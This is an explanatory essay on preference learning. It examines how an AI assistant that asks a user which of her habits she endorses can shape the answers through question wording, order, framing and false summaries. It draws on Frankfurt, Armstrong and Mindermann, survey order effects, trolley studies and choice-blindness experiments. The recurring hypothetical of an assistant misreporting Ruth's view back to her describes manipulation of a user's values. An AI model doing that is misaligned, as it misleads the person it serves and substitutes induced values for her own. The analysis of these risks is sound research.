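# How asking people about their own values can change the answers

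## Higher-order judgments and why an AI would ask for them

A higher-order judgment is a judgment that people make about their own preferences or ways of deciding. A smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes has made one. Philosophers have used such judgments since the 1970s to explain free will and personhood. AI safety researchers took them up for a more practical purpose. A machine that acts on someone's behalf has to distinguish the habits that express that person's values from those that are mistakes, which it cannot do from behavior alone. One proposal is to ask the person which of their desires and habits they approve and which they disown, and have the machine serve the ones they approve.

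The proposal's weak point is that the way a machine asks people which of their desires they approve of may change their answers. Wording, question order, accompanying explanations and time for reflection may all have this effect, so the machine may report values that its own questions produced.

Consider Ruth, a freelance translator who works past nine on most evenings and leaves large jobs untouched until a few days before they are due. She gives an AI assistant control of her calendar. If the delays are the mistake, the assistant should start her on large jobs early and block whatever distracts her. If the long hours are the mistake, it should turn work down and close the calendar at six. The calendar clearly shows both habits but not which one is the mistake, so the assistant asks Ruth.

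### Desires about desires

The vocabulary for Ruth's predicament comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university summary of the article, defines his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A person's will consists of the first-order desires that move them to act. A second-order desire is a desire about a first-order desire. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves the person to act. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without the matching volition is a therapist who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want to end up taking the drug.

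Frankfurt then describes three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain but fails. The willing addict wants the drug and is glad to want it; if the craving faded, he would try to get it back. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should move him and acts on whichever is strongest. All three take the drug, so an observer who recorded only that fact could not tell them apart, although what would count as helping them differs a good deal.

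The assistant's question to Ruth is somewhat broader than Frankfurt's scheme because it covers habits as well as desires. A first-order preference is a preference about the world or about one's own actions. A higher-order judgment is about those preferences or the person's ways of deciding. The most common kind is the meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how to weigh them. Endorsement is a person's approval of one of their own preferences, principles or ways of deciding. The elicitor is whoever or whatever asks the questions and records the answers, such as a friend, a survey or an AI system.

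Philosophers disagree about which attitude amounts to endorsement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt relied on a higher-order desire in his early work and on a separate attitude of "satisfaction" in his later work. Gary Watson looked instead to the judgment that one's action makes sense in terms of one's values, and Michael Bratman to whether one's motives conform to one's policies. Ruth might wish she did not feel like putting work off, yet judge that a slow week before a hard job makes sense given what she cares about, and have no policy on the subject. The assistant could therefore get different results depending on which of these it asks about, even if Ruth answers honestly each time. Philosophers also disagree about whether higher-order attitudes deserve any special authority. Watson, quoted in Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification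 and Satisfaction*, asked what ties them to "oneself" more closely than other desires, and Knobe (2024) argues in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* that second-order desires are not what matters.

### Why conduct alone does not separate values from biases

If the assistant watched Ruth for longer instead of asking her, it might still misjudge what she wants. The standard technique for learning from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from what a person does. This function scores each action in each situation according to what the person wants. The technique usually assumes that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random slips. But Ruth delays before every large job, so her errors, if they are errors, do not look random.

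Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer stops assuming the person is rational and tries to infer the person's goals and failings together. In their set-up, the policy π specifies what the person does in every situation, and the reward function R specifies what the person wants. The planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The observer's task is to find the right pair, and Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by giving the observer perfect knowledge of π, so that watching the person further would add no information.

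It does not help, because observation cannot rule out any reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π, namely the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Their own example shows two less artificial pairings. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and calls because she has taken his confidence at face value and expects to lose. In the second case she is making a mistake, because she will probably win the money she was trying to give away. Her call is therefore consistent with either a sound method and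 one goal or a poor method and the opposite goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann grant that a human observer could work out what Alice wants by watching her in other hands, such as one where she can see Bob's cards, but only because human observers bring many assumptions with them. If Alice folds a hand she knows would win, most people would conclude that she wants Bob to win. Her play is equally consistent with loving money and panicking whenever she is certain to win. Observers would find that panic strange because of their own ideas about people, which the record of play doesn't contain.

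Perhaps, then, the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. This is the Occam's razor of the title, and the main result of the paper is that it fails too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Among the simplest pairs that fit any policy they find three absurd ones. Applied to Ruth, they are these:

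- She wants nothing, and merely does what she does. (The reward is zero everywhere.)
- She wants each thing she does at the moment she does it, so she never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of each thing she does, and gets it wrong every time.

A short program can build any of the three from Ruth's policy, so none is much more complex than the policy itself. A sensible account of Ruth also has a mirror image, in which the reward function R becomes its negative, −R, and the planner pursues the reverse of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the mirror image produces the same behaviour, and it is about as simple as the original.

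Simplicity depends on the programming language, and one could design a perverse language in which the sensible account is the shortest. The results hold for languages that can express a handful of basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to fix the exact size of every bias in every situation, and because centuries of work on human rationality have not produced a simple recipe. The mirror-image problem remains even if this conjecture is false. If the sensible account of Ruth were as short as any, the assistant still could not use simplicity to decide whether to pursue her reward function or its exact opposite.

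The observer lacks what the paper calls a normative assumption, an assumption about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observation can supply one. Armstrong and Mindermann reason that people must share some of these assumptions, since they judge one another irrational all the time and often agree in those judgments.

### Letting the person say what counts as a bias

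Ruth herself is an obvious place to look for the missing assumption. Stuart Armstrong explored this in an early proposal, *Learning (meta-)preferences*. He starts from irrationalities that don't fit a model of true preferences plus noise. People procrastinate although they would generally prefer to get on with things. They hold prejudices they don't want. Addicts may want to stay addicted, but if they had never started, they would have wanted never to start. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known scheme for learning preferences, assumes that the human knows the true reward function and tries to maximise it. Since that assumption is false, Armstrong sees nothing in the design that determines whether the AI should believe what people do or what they say they want.

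His remedy is to include the person's judgments about their own preferences in the model. The AI starts from revealed preferences, the ones a person's choices would express if taken at face value, and corrects them with a bias term to get the reward function it should serve. Only the person's higher-order preferences determine what counts as a bias: "Something only counts as a bias if the human endorses it as a bias". An outside expert's list of cognitive errors therefore doesn't count unless the person accepts it.

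Armstrong sorts the relevant judgments into two categories. An unendorsed factor pushes a person towards a decision but is something the person would rather be without, such as prejudice or worry. Decision desiderata are properties that people want their decision-making to have but that it lacks, such as consistency over short periods. He admits that the categories overlap, because inconsistency over time can also be described as the time of the decision being an unendorsed factor. Ruth could put her delays in either category. She might want to be rid of the dread she feels before a large job, or wish that the plan she makes on Monday still held on Thursday.

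Some unendorsed factors would come from the AI's model of the person and not from the person. Human choices are less orderly than a reward function requires, so an AI that fits one to them anyway will have to invent odd influences to explain the choices that don't fit. Armstrong imagines an AI concluding that the position of Venus affects someone's enjoyment of cigarettes. The person can reject that influence, and the AI learns to discard it.

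People can also judge their own judgments about preferences. Armstrong illustrates this with two examples. In the first, an old joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. When the waitress comes back to say that there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would rather not decide like that, so they have a meta-preference that options they do not take should not affect their choice. In the second example, a guest takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy. The guest would have chosen differently if the largest piece had been missing, so this choice breaks the same rule, but it is reasonable. The wish for that piece of cake is a first-order preference, the rule about unchosen options is a second-order preference, and the verdict that politeness may override the rule is a third-order judgment. Armstrong allows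 only one further level, because the process might not converge if the levels continued forever.

He also needs a way to resolve conflicts between levels. He has no worked-out method of weighing them, so he lets the higher level win. For example, a third-order wish to protect one's imagination could cancel part of a second-order wish to stop procrastinating. If Ruth believes that her best phrasing comes to her while she procrastinates, the assistant should not try to stop all of her procrastinating.

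### The answer decides which other preferences count

People know their own meta-preferences imperfectly, so one way for the AI to infer them is to work out what the person would have explicitly endorsed if asked. Armstrong saw that the AI can then influence the meta-preference by its choice of questions. He suggested that it might learn from data it cannot affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. Changing what a person endorses through the way they are asked is steering, whether or not anyone intends it. It can happen through a framing effect, in which describing the same options differently changes the answer, or through an order effect, in which an earlier question changes it.

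Pollsters have long known that questions can distort answers, but the distortion can do much more damage when a question asks people to judge their own behavior. Suppose Ruth's calendar shows her working late on 60 evenings out of 100 and putting off a job on the other 40. If an assistant misread five of the entries, it might count 65 and 35, and its picture of her would be slightly off. But if the wording of its question tipped Ruth into calling the delays a mistake, the assistant would treat all 40 of those evenings as evidence of what is wrong with her instead of what she wants. If the wording tipped her the other way, it would do the same with the 60 late evenings. The assistant could therefore make nearly opposite plans from the same calendar, depending on how it worded the question.

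More data would reduce the effect of the misread entries, but it would not correct the mistaken endorsement, because the assistant now sorts each new evening by the rule it took from Ruth's answer. If she later complains that she misses her idle afternoons, the assistant has grounds to treat the complaint as another symptom. Only another higher-order judgment could overturn the rule, and the assistant would have to ask for that too.

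Armstrong and Mindermann raised a similar worry. They considered letting people assess their own rationality but concluded that this would not be a simple solution, because the assessment depends on the person's history and the framing of the issue. They cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some participants reversed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

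Ruth's case also shows that careful wording may not be enough. Asking which of two habits is the mistake presupposes that one of them is. She might approve of both, as a normal part of working to deadlines, or of neither. She might also resemble Frankfurt's wanton on this one point, having never taken a view on which habit should govern her. In that case the assistant has no existing endorsement to discover, and any view Ruth reports will be one she formed because it asked.

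## How wording and question order change what people endorse

If Ruth has no settled view of her delays, the one she forms may depend on the order of the assistant's questions. The assistant has three:

- In March you left a contract until three days before it was due, and delivered it on time. Was that a mistake?
- In May you meant to start a medical manual on Monday, started on Friday, and delivered it on time. Was that a mistake?
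- Is leaving large jobs until late a mistake that I should correct?

If Ruth is asked about the contract first, she thinks of the client, who got a good translation on the agreed day, and says the delay was not a mistake. The manual also arrived on time, so she would find it odd to condemn that delay after excusing the first, and she excuses it too. By the time she is asked the general question, she has excused both delays, and she says the habit is fine.

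If she is asked about the manual first, she thinks of the plan she broke and the four evenings of dread that followed, and she calls that a mistake. She remembers dreading the contract as well, so she calls that a mistake too, and then says the same of the habit.

In both orders, the first question brings one consideration to mind, and Ruth makes her next answer consistent with her first. She answers honestly and cares about both punctuality and dread. Ruth is invented, and real people may not follow this pattern as neatly. Most of the evidence that they do follow it comes from surveys of ordinary opinions, which don't directly test higher-order judgments.

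### Reporters from a communist country

Armstrong's post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites an old American survey about press freedom. When the question about communist journalists came first, 36% of respondents agreed that they should be allowed to report freely from the United States, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be allowed to report freely from the Soviet Union. When the question about American journalists came first, 90% supported allowing them to report freely, and 73% supported the same for communist journalists.

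Armstrong dates the answers to 1950. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, date the experiment to 1948 and its publication, by Hyman and Sheatsley, to 1950. They give 37% and 73% for the communist reporters, so the one-point difference from Armstrong is presumably rounding. They give no figures for the American reporters. If Armstrong's figures are right, at most 36% of the people who heard the communist question first agreed to both kinds of reporter. Among those who heard the American question first, 90% agreed to American reporters and 73% to communist ones, so at least 63% agreed to both.

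Armstrong thinks that most respondents had weak attachments to both press freedom and their country, and that the first question triggered one more strongly than the other. He thinks it is a mistake to ask what their real values were. Survey researchers have a more specific explanation, the norm of even-handedness. People asked only about communist reporters think about communists, but people who have just said their own reporters should have access notice that fairness requires giving communist reporters the same. According to Stark and colleagues, this can happen only if respondents accept the norm, favor one side over the other, and haven't thought of the norm before the second question.

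In Ruth's case her answer about the contract bound her, and the mere mention of the contract would not have done so. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, checked whether the same was true of the reporters, using a later run of the experiment by the survey researchers Schuman and Presser. Hearing the Russian question first made people less willing to let American reporters cover the Soviet Union, but only if they had refused the Russians. Among those who refused, 21.6% allowed American reporters when the Russian question came first and 40.0% when it came second. Among those who admitted the Russians, nearly everyone allowed American reporters in either order. (The column headings in Smith's table are reversed, but his text and the totals show which group is which.)

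The comparison is imperfect, as Smith notes, because the order also changed how many people refused the Russians. When the Russian question came first, 74 people refused, but only 40 did when it came second, and those 40 refused despite any influence from their earlier answer. A 1982 experiment on compulsory national service gives some further support. In it, 43.4% of respondents strongly supported a year's service for young men when that question came first, but 33.1% did when it followed the same question about women. Depending on how Smith grouped the answers, the drop occurred either entirely or mainly among people who opposed service for women.

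The reporters effect has since shrunk. Schuman and Presser found a considerably smaller one in 1980, according to Stark and colleagues. The counts that Smith took from Schuman and Presser give about 57% support for the Russian reporters when that question came first and 76% when it came second. That gap is 19 points, compared with 36 in the 1948 experiment. Support for the American reporters was about 83% when that question came first and 66% when it came second.

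Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues repeated two classic experiments, though not the one about reporters, with 25,640 respondents in 12 countries. One of them also depends on even-handedness. In 1947, 23% of Americans would have let labor unions spend money on election campaigns when that question came first, but only 16% after a question about businesses. Support for spending by businesses rose from about 13% to 24% when it followed the question about unions. In the 2014 American repeat, support shifted in the same directions by five to six points. The effect also appeared in five of the six other countries where people favored one side over the other, and in none of the four samples where they didn't. That is what one would expect if people were adjusting their second answer to fit their first, since someone who feels the same about unions and businesses has no difference to even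 out.

Their other experiment shows that a second answer can also move away from the first. In 1979, 60.7% of Americans would have allowed a married woman who wanted no more children to have an abortion. When people were first asked about abortion where the baby was likely to have a serious defect, 48.1% would. The later American samples showed drops of 10.2 and 5.5 points, though the smaller was only marginally significant. The drop also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people found the two reasons about equally good. This casts doubt on the explanation that wanting no more children seems a weak reason beside a birth defect. Smith found the drop equally large among people who had said yes and people who had said no to abortion for a birth defect, which suggests that in this case asking the first question caused the drop, whatever the answer. An assistant that knew only the order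 in which it had asked Ruth two questions could not tell which way to correct her second answer.

Pollsters can tolerate much of this variation. When Stark and colleagues compared countries, support in one question order correlated with support in the other at between 0.91 and 0.99, so either order would have led to nearly the same conclusions about which countries were more permissive. Ruth's assistant, however, needs to know whether she approves of her delays, which her rank among translators would not show.

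### From particular cases to a principle

Whether to let in a foreign reporter is a first-order question. A general moral principle is closer to what the assistant wants from Ruth, because people use it to decide which of their reactions to particular cases to keep, but it is still not a judgment about one's own desires. With that reservation, two studies of professional philosophers provide the best evidence that question order affects anything above ordinary opinions.

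Both use the trolley problem. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Many people accept the first and reject the second. The standard justification is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect.

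In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented pairs of cases in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups. People who read Push first tended to condemn both it and Switch. People who read Switch first tended to approve of it, but this didn't lead them to approve of Push. Order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the comparison groups.

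After reading all the cases, every philosopher answered a question about the doctrine itself: is using one person's death as a means of saving several better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect? In a blog post on the study, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of those who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The gap was larger when the order of a second pair of cases shifted answers in the same direction. These cases were about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. Specialists in ethics were no less affected by order than other philosophers.

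Schwitzgebel and Cushman published a second study in 2015. The table sets the percentages endorsing the doctrine side by side.

| Study and group | Order that favors telling the cases apart | Order that favors treating them alike |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, philosophers, one pair | 62% | 46% |
| 2012, philosophers, two pairs | 70% | 28% |
| 2012, PhDs with ethics as a specialty or competence, two pairs | 62% | 29% |
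| 2015, philosophers, one pair | 59% | 62% |
| 2015, non-philosophers, one pair | 51% | 58% |

In 2012, Schwitzgebel interpreted the results as a sign that skill in philosophy lies less in applying principles consistently than in finding principles to justify judgments already made. The full results were more mixed than the table suggests. The order of cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed a principle about moral luck, but not whether they endorsed one about actions and omissions. For non-philosophers, order affected endorsement of the second principle but not the first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) themselves call this evidence tentative in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*.

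Their 2015 study had 497 respondents with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read Switch and either Push or a version called Drop, in random order. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor. Respondents rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a moderately large effect (a standardized difference of 0.62). When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first.

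This time the shift did not extend to endorsement of the doctrine. Among philosophers, endorsement differed by three points in the direction opposite to the prediction, and the confidence interval allowed for a difference of at most six points in the predicted direction. Among non-philosophers, it differed by seven points, also opposite to the prediction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman could not explain the non-philosophers' result, although they had found the same thing in 2012.

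The new study's conditions differed from the original's, so this may not be a plain failure to replicate. Half of the respondents were instructed to reflect, and disaster scenarios came between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine. Only 66 of the philosophers were in conditions close to the original and unaware of the earlier research, too few to exclude an effect of the original size. The new study also left out the moral-luck cases, so the jump from 28% to 70%, the most alarming result in this literature, still rests on one experiment.

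In the 2015 study, the choice of cases mattered more than their order. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the doctrine after reading Push and 50% after reading Drop, although the doctrine treats the two alike because both use the victim's death as a means. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that pushing someone by hand widened the gap between the two cases, and that people then used the doctrine to justify it. The difference among philosophers was smaller and could have been due to chance. But philosophers did shift on another principle, whether personal, face-to-face harm is worse than impersonal harm. After Drop, 32% called it *better*, compared with 22% after Push. This is a separate worry for Ruth's assistant, which has to choose which two jobs to ask about as well as which to mention first.

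### Expertise, reflection and the wording of the options

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the 2015 study largely to give the people most practiced in examining their own judgments the best chance of resisting such effects. They told half of the respondents to consider arguments on both sides, other versions of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These respondents took about twice as long over the trolley cases (a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first) and distinguished between the cases more often, but the order of the cases affected their judgments just as much.

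Expertise did not detectably reduce order effects either. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it or reported a stable opinion about it before the experiment showed effects at least as large as other philosophers did. Among specialists in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between these groups might be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that studying ethics makes people more prone to order effects. Half a minute of extra thought is a weak test of reflection, and days or months could have a different effect.

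The same respondents showed a framing effect. They read about a disaster expected to kill several hundred people, and chose between a program certain to save some of them and a gamble that would probably save nobody but might save everyone. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they were described by how many would die. Among the non-philosophers, the share rose from 43% to 83%. Ruth's assistant could accidentally create a similar effect, since it could ask about the same fortnight with either "Do you want to keep the freedom to start when you like?" or "Do you want to go on putting things off?"

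The psychologist David Mandel has argued that this response may be sensible. People may take "200 will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which makes the safe program more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Experts would know the numbers are meant to be exact, yet they showed the effect too. And when respondents went on to a similar disaster with the opposite wording, their choices were closer to those of people who had seen the two wordings in the reverse order, although Mandel's reading should have applied equally to both disasters.

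Later experiments on philosophers' expertise have found much the same. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a Daily Nous guest post by researchers in the field, concludes that philosophers might at best resist particular irrelevant factors in particular circumstances.

### When an earlier question teaches something

A change in an answer need not be a distortion, although the discussion so far has treated it as one. Someone who has just thought about American reporters in Moscow may remember that press access is usually reciprocal, which is a good reason to think again about Russian reporters in Washington.

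Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, develop this into a general reply. They separate genuine order effects from what they call updating effects, and argue that an updating effect is not by itself a reason to distrust a judgment. Memory, perception, testimony and careful deliberation all depend on what came before, so if that made a judgment unreliable, hardly any judgment would be reliable. They argue that knowing the order is not enough to tell whether updating has improved a judgment, and they don't claim that it always does.

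Horne and Livengood also describe an experiment in which a single case changed a general belief. Participants rated their agreement with several controversial beliefs, judged a series of moral dilemmas, and then rated the beliefs again. One dilemma, about a transplant, bore on one of the beliefs. The experimenters hid it among the other dilemmas, and labeled only the ends of the rating scale so that participants could not easily recall and adjust their earlier ratings. Horne and Livengood think the participants were probably reporting what they now believed. If so, the participants had treated the dilemma as a counterexample, as philosophers hope people will.

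Updating can explain the reporters survey reasonably well, at least for the second answers, because the people giving them had considered something that the people answering first had not. It might also explain why Switch looks worse after Push, if Push draws attention to the death of the one person. The 2012 result about double effect is harder to explain by updating. The philosophers read all the cases before answering the question about the doctrine, so both groups had the same material to learn from. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, the same evidence should lead to the same belief regardless of its order. Sarnoff (2025) writes in *The Structure of Sequential Updating* that most research on updating over time has tested this implication of Bayesian reasoning.

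Order independence has exceptions, and Horne and Livengood use them. People are often unsure of the evidence itself, and a more general rule, Jeffrey conditionalization, allows for that. Let *p* be the claim that Ruth's habit is a mistake and *e* the claim that delay spoils her work. Her new confidence (Cr) in *p* is then

Cr_new(p) = Cr_old(p | e) × Cr_new(e) + Cr_old(p | not e) × Cr_new(not e).

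Suppose thinking about the contract always leaves her 20% confident in *e*, and thinking about the manual always leaves her 80% confident. Then whichever job comes last will settle her view of the habit, without her breaking the rule. This is not a very convincing defense of the philosophers, because it gives the last case the most influence, whereas in the trolley experiments people carried their verdict on Push forward to Switch.

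Jeremy Pierce, a commenter on Schwitzgebel's post, made a different objection. Some philosophers hold that principles should be drawn from judgments about cases, so a philosopher who changes a principle when those judgments change is following the method correctly. Schwitzgebel did not deny that people might reach a true principle this way, but objected that the judgments had shifted for reasons the philosophers themselves would not accept.

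Even if Ruth updated reasonably, her endorsement could still be a product of how the assistant elicited it. Perhaps she learned from the contract that punctuality is what matters, or from the manual to take dread seriously, but the assistant would still have chosen which lesson came first.

### Whether higher-order judgments are easier to move

In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong writes that most people have not considered questions of metaethics (what moral claims rest on), so their opinions about them will be "even more subject to random influences" than their ordinary opinions. He offers no data for this, but infers it from his view that people are most changeable on the issues they have thought about least.

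That view is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Smith found that question order changed the answers of people in the middle of two attitude scales more than those of people at the relevant extreme, and suspected that many in the middle had no fixed opinion. People in the middle of one scale were also less likely to vote, but this wasn't true of the other scale, and neither middle group contained more poorly educated people than average. Smith called the explanation plausible but unproven. The findings on philosophers are evidence against Armstrong on this point, since the answers of those who had thought longest about trolley cases were no more stable than anyone else's.

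The 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman comes closest to a direct comparison, because it measured judgments about cases and endorsement of principles in the same people. Order clearly changed the judgments but had no reliable effect on the principles in the expected direction. This appears to count against Armstrong, but the test put less direct pressure on the principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order of the cases, so the principles could shift only if people first changed their minds about the cases and then saw a connection, with other scenarios in between. A fair test would apply the same pressure directly to both, for instance by rewording a question about last Tuesday's delay and a question about whether Ruth wants to be someone who delays. It would also need to measure how much her answers vary from day to day when the wording stays the same.

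Armstrong's ranking of the two levels remains a conjecture until someone runs such a test. His weaker claim, that contingent influences can reach the higher level at all, has better support from the 2012 result and from the differences between Push and Drop. But that support concerns principles about harming other people, and none of these experimenters asked anyone which of their own desires they would rather be without.

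## How explanations create endorsements

Suppose Ruth answers the assistant's three questions and it reports back, "You see your delays as a mistake and want my help to stop." She had said only that the delays bother her in some months. The assistant asks why she sees them as a mistake, and Ruth explains, drawing on her memory of the dread. She has now argued for a view she had not quite stated. The assistant could also have explained this itself, by pointing to the sleep she lost in May and to research on stress and deadlines.

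The two influences need separate evidence. Psychologists have secretly altered questionnaires to study people who defend a view that someone has attributed to them. Researchers have studied the effect of hearing an AI's reasons by instructing chatbots to persuade people. Almost all of these experiments measured opinions on public policy, which limits what they can show about how Ruth judges her own habits.

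### Defending an answer one never gave

Choice blindness occurs when people fail to notice that an answer presented as theirs is not the one they gave. In the original 2005 experiment, people looked at photos of two faces and chose the more attractive one, and the experimenters sometimes handed them the other photo as their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had not chosen.

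Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the method to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Eighty-one rated general moral principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The other 79 rated statements that applied the same principles to issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government may monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

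Participants rated statements in a questionnaire on a clipboard. Some statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper that covered reversed versions of them. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of glue and came off the page. When they turned back, their ratings were beside statements that meant the opposite. The experimenter asked them to read out and explain three ratings, two of them now reversed, and summed up each with a phrase like "so you do agree that...".

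Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as noticed if the participant corrected it, showed any sign of surprise at the time, or said afterwards that something had felt wrong, even if they said so only after the experimenter had demonstrated the trick. By this generous standard, participants noticed 44.4% of the reversed principles and 50.0% of the reversed issues, and 69% of them missed at least one reversal.

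Many then argued for the position they had rejected. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that at least one explanation supported the opposite of the original view. Participants missed reversals even when their original ratings were extreme. They missed 31.4% of the reversals of their most extreme ratings, and the average missed reversal moved a rating by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

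Hall and colleagues had expected principles to be easier to reverse than issues, because abstract statements leave more room for exceptions. They found no significant difference overall, though among politically active people, those who rated issues noticed more reversals on the spot than those who rated principles. The comparison bears on Armstrong's conjecture that people's more abstract judgments are easier to move, because the experimenters applied the same pressure to both principles and issues. The result gives the conjecture little support, but with only about 270 usable reversals in total, they could easily have missed a true difference of ten points.

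One of the principles is fairly close to a higher-order judgment. It states that being moral means following society's rules rather than weighing the consequences of one's actions, which is a view about how to decide. Hall and colleagues found no differences among the individual principles, so participants presumably missed this reversal about as often as the others. But the principle concerns what morality requires of everyone, and a person could accept it without wanting to change how they decide.

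Hall and colleagues doubt that some participants noticed the reversals and were too polite to object, because participants could easily have said they had misread the form, and because those who had missed the reversals seemed surprised when told. But the original answer may leave some trace. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar procedure in Argentina and found that people were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they had not detected the change.

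### What giving reasons adds

Hall and colleagues revealed the trick straight away, so they couldn't tell whether the reversed views would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues waited a week in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), which reports two experiments at Lund University with 140 and 232 people. Participants used a tablet to mark their agreement with 12 policy proposals, such as moving control of Swedish schools from local councils to the state, on a line from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed them four of their ratings, after its software had moved two of them across the midpoint.

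Half of the participants only had to read out each proposal and say what their rating meant. The others also had to explain why they held that view, while the experimenter avoided any discussion. Everyone could change a rating by pressing a button. They rated the proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

Participants accepted about half of the altered ratings in both experiments. The following figures, from Strandberg and colleagues' pooled estimates for those accepted ratings, show how far people's later answers had moved towards the false rating.

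| What participants did | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the false rating | about 20 points | about 10 points |
| Acknowledged it and gave reasons | about 30 points | about 20 points |

The effect of acknowledging the rating roughly halved in a week. The extra ten points from giving reasons did not appear to fade, though the estimate is imprecise. After the week, 41% of the accepted ratings in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer, compared with 12% and 17% of ratings that nobody had altered.

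These results probably overstate the effect of giving reasons. In both experiments, people who had to explain themselves corrected about ten percentage points more of the altered ratings than people who did not. The difference was not statistically significant once Strandberg and colleagues allowed for other influences. But if explaining helps people with firm views catch the error, those who still accept it will be the people whose views are easiest to change. Across all altered ratings, corrected or not, giving reasons added only about three points, which was not distinguishable from chance in either experiment. Asking Ruth "why?" may therefore help her spot a false report, but also entrench it if she misses it.

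The timing of the explanations suggests that a false rating can influence people even after they correct it. Among people who accepted a false rating, those who talked longer did not shift further towards it, but among people who corrected one, those who took longer did. Strandberg and colleagues noticed informally that such people often began to argue for the false rating before they realized that something was wrong.

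Strandberg and colleagues explain the shift as self-perception. People often infer their own attitudes as they would someone else's, from what they have apparently said and done. A participant has a faint memory of one answer and a clear record of another, and settles somewhere between them. Strandberg and colleagues consider this a reasonable response to strange evidence. If they are right, the effect should be larger when the record is more authoritative. Ruth's assistant keeps her calendar and every conversation they have had, so she has good reason to trust its account of what she said over her own memory.

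The 2018 study measured only opinions on policy, and Strandberg and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to personal values. The earlier results on moral principles suggest that values are vulnerable too, but other research has found that values change slowly, after major life events, or not at all. The Lund group's page (Choice Blindness Lab, 2021) lists the effect of false feedback on "meta-attitudes" as work in progress. The group has used similar language for judgments of how certain or important an opinion is, which are different from judgments of whether one would rather not hold it.

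*Depolarizing American voters* comes somewhat closer to showing how people judge themselves. After false feedback about their answers, voters saw themselves, at least for the moment, as more open to rival candidates. But they only described themselves this way and did not say whether they approved of it.

### When the AI supplies the reasons

The Lund experimenters offered participants no arguments, but a conversational AI can offer dozens. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how such arguments affect people's political views. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that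 had no persuasive conversation.

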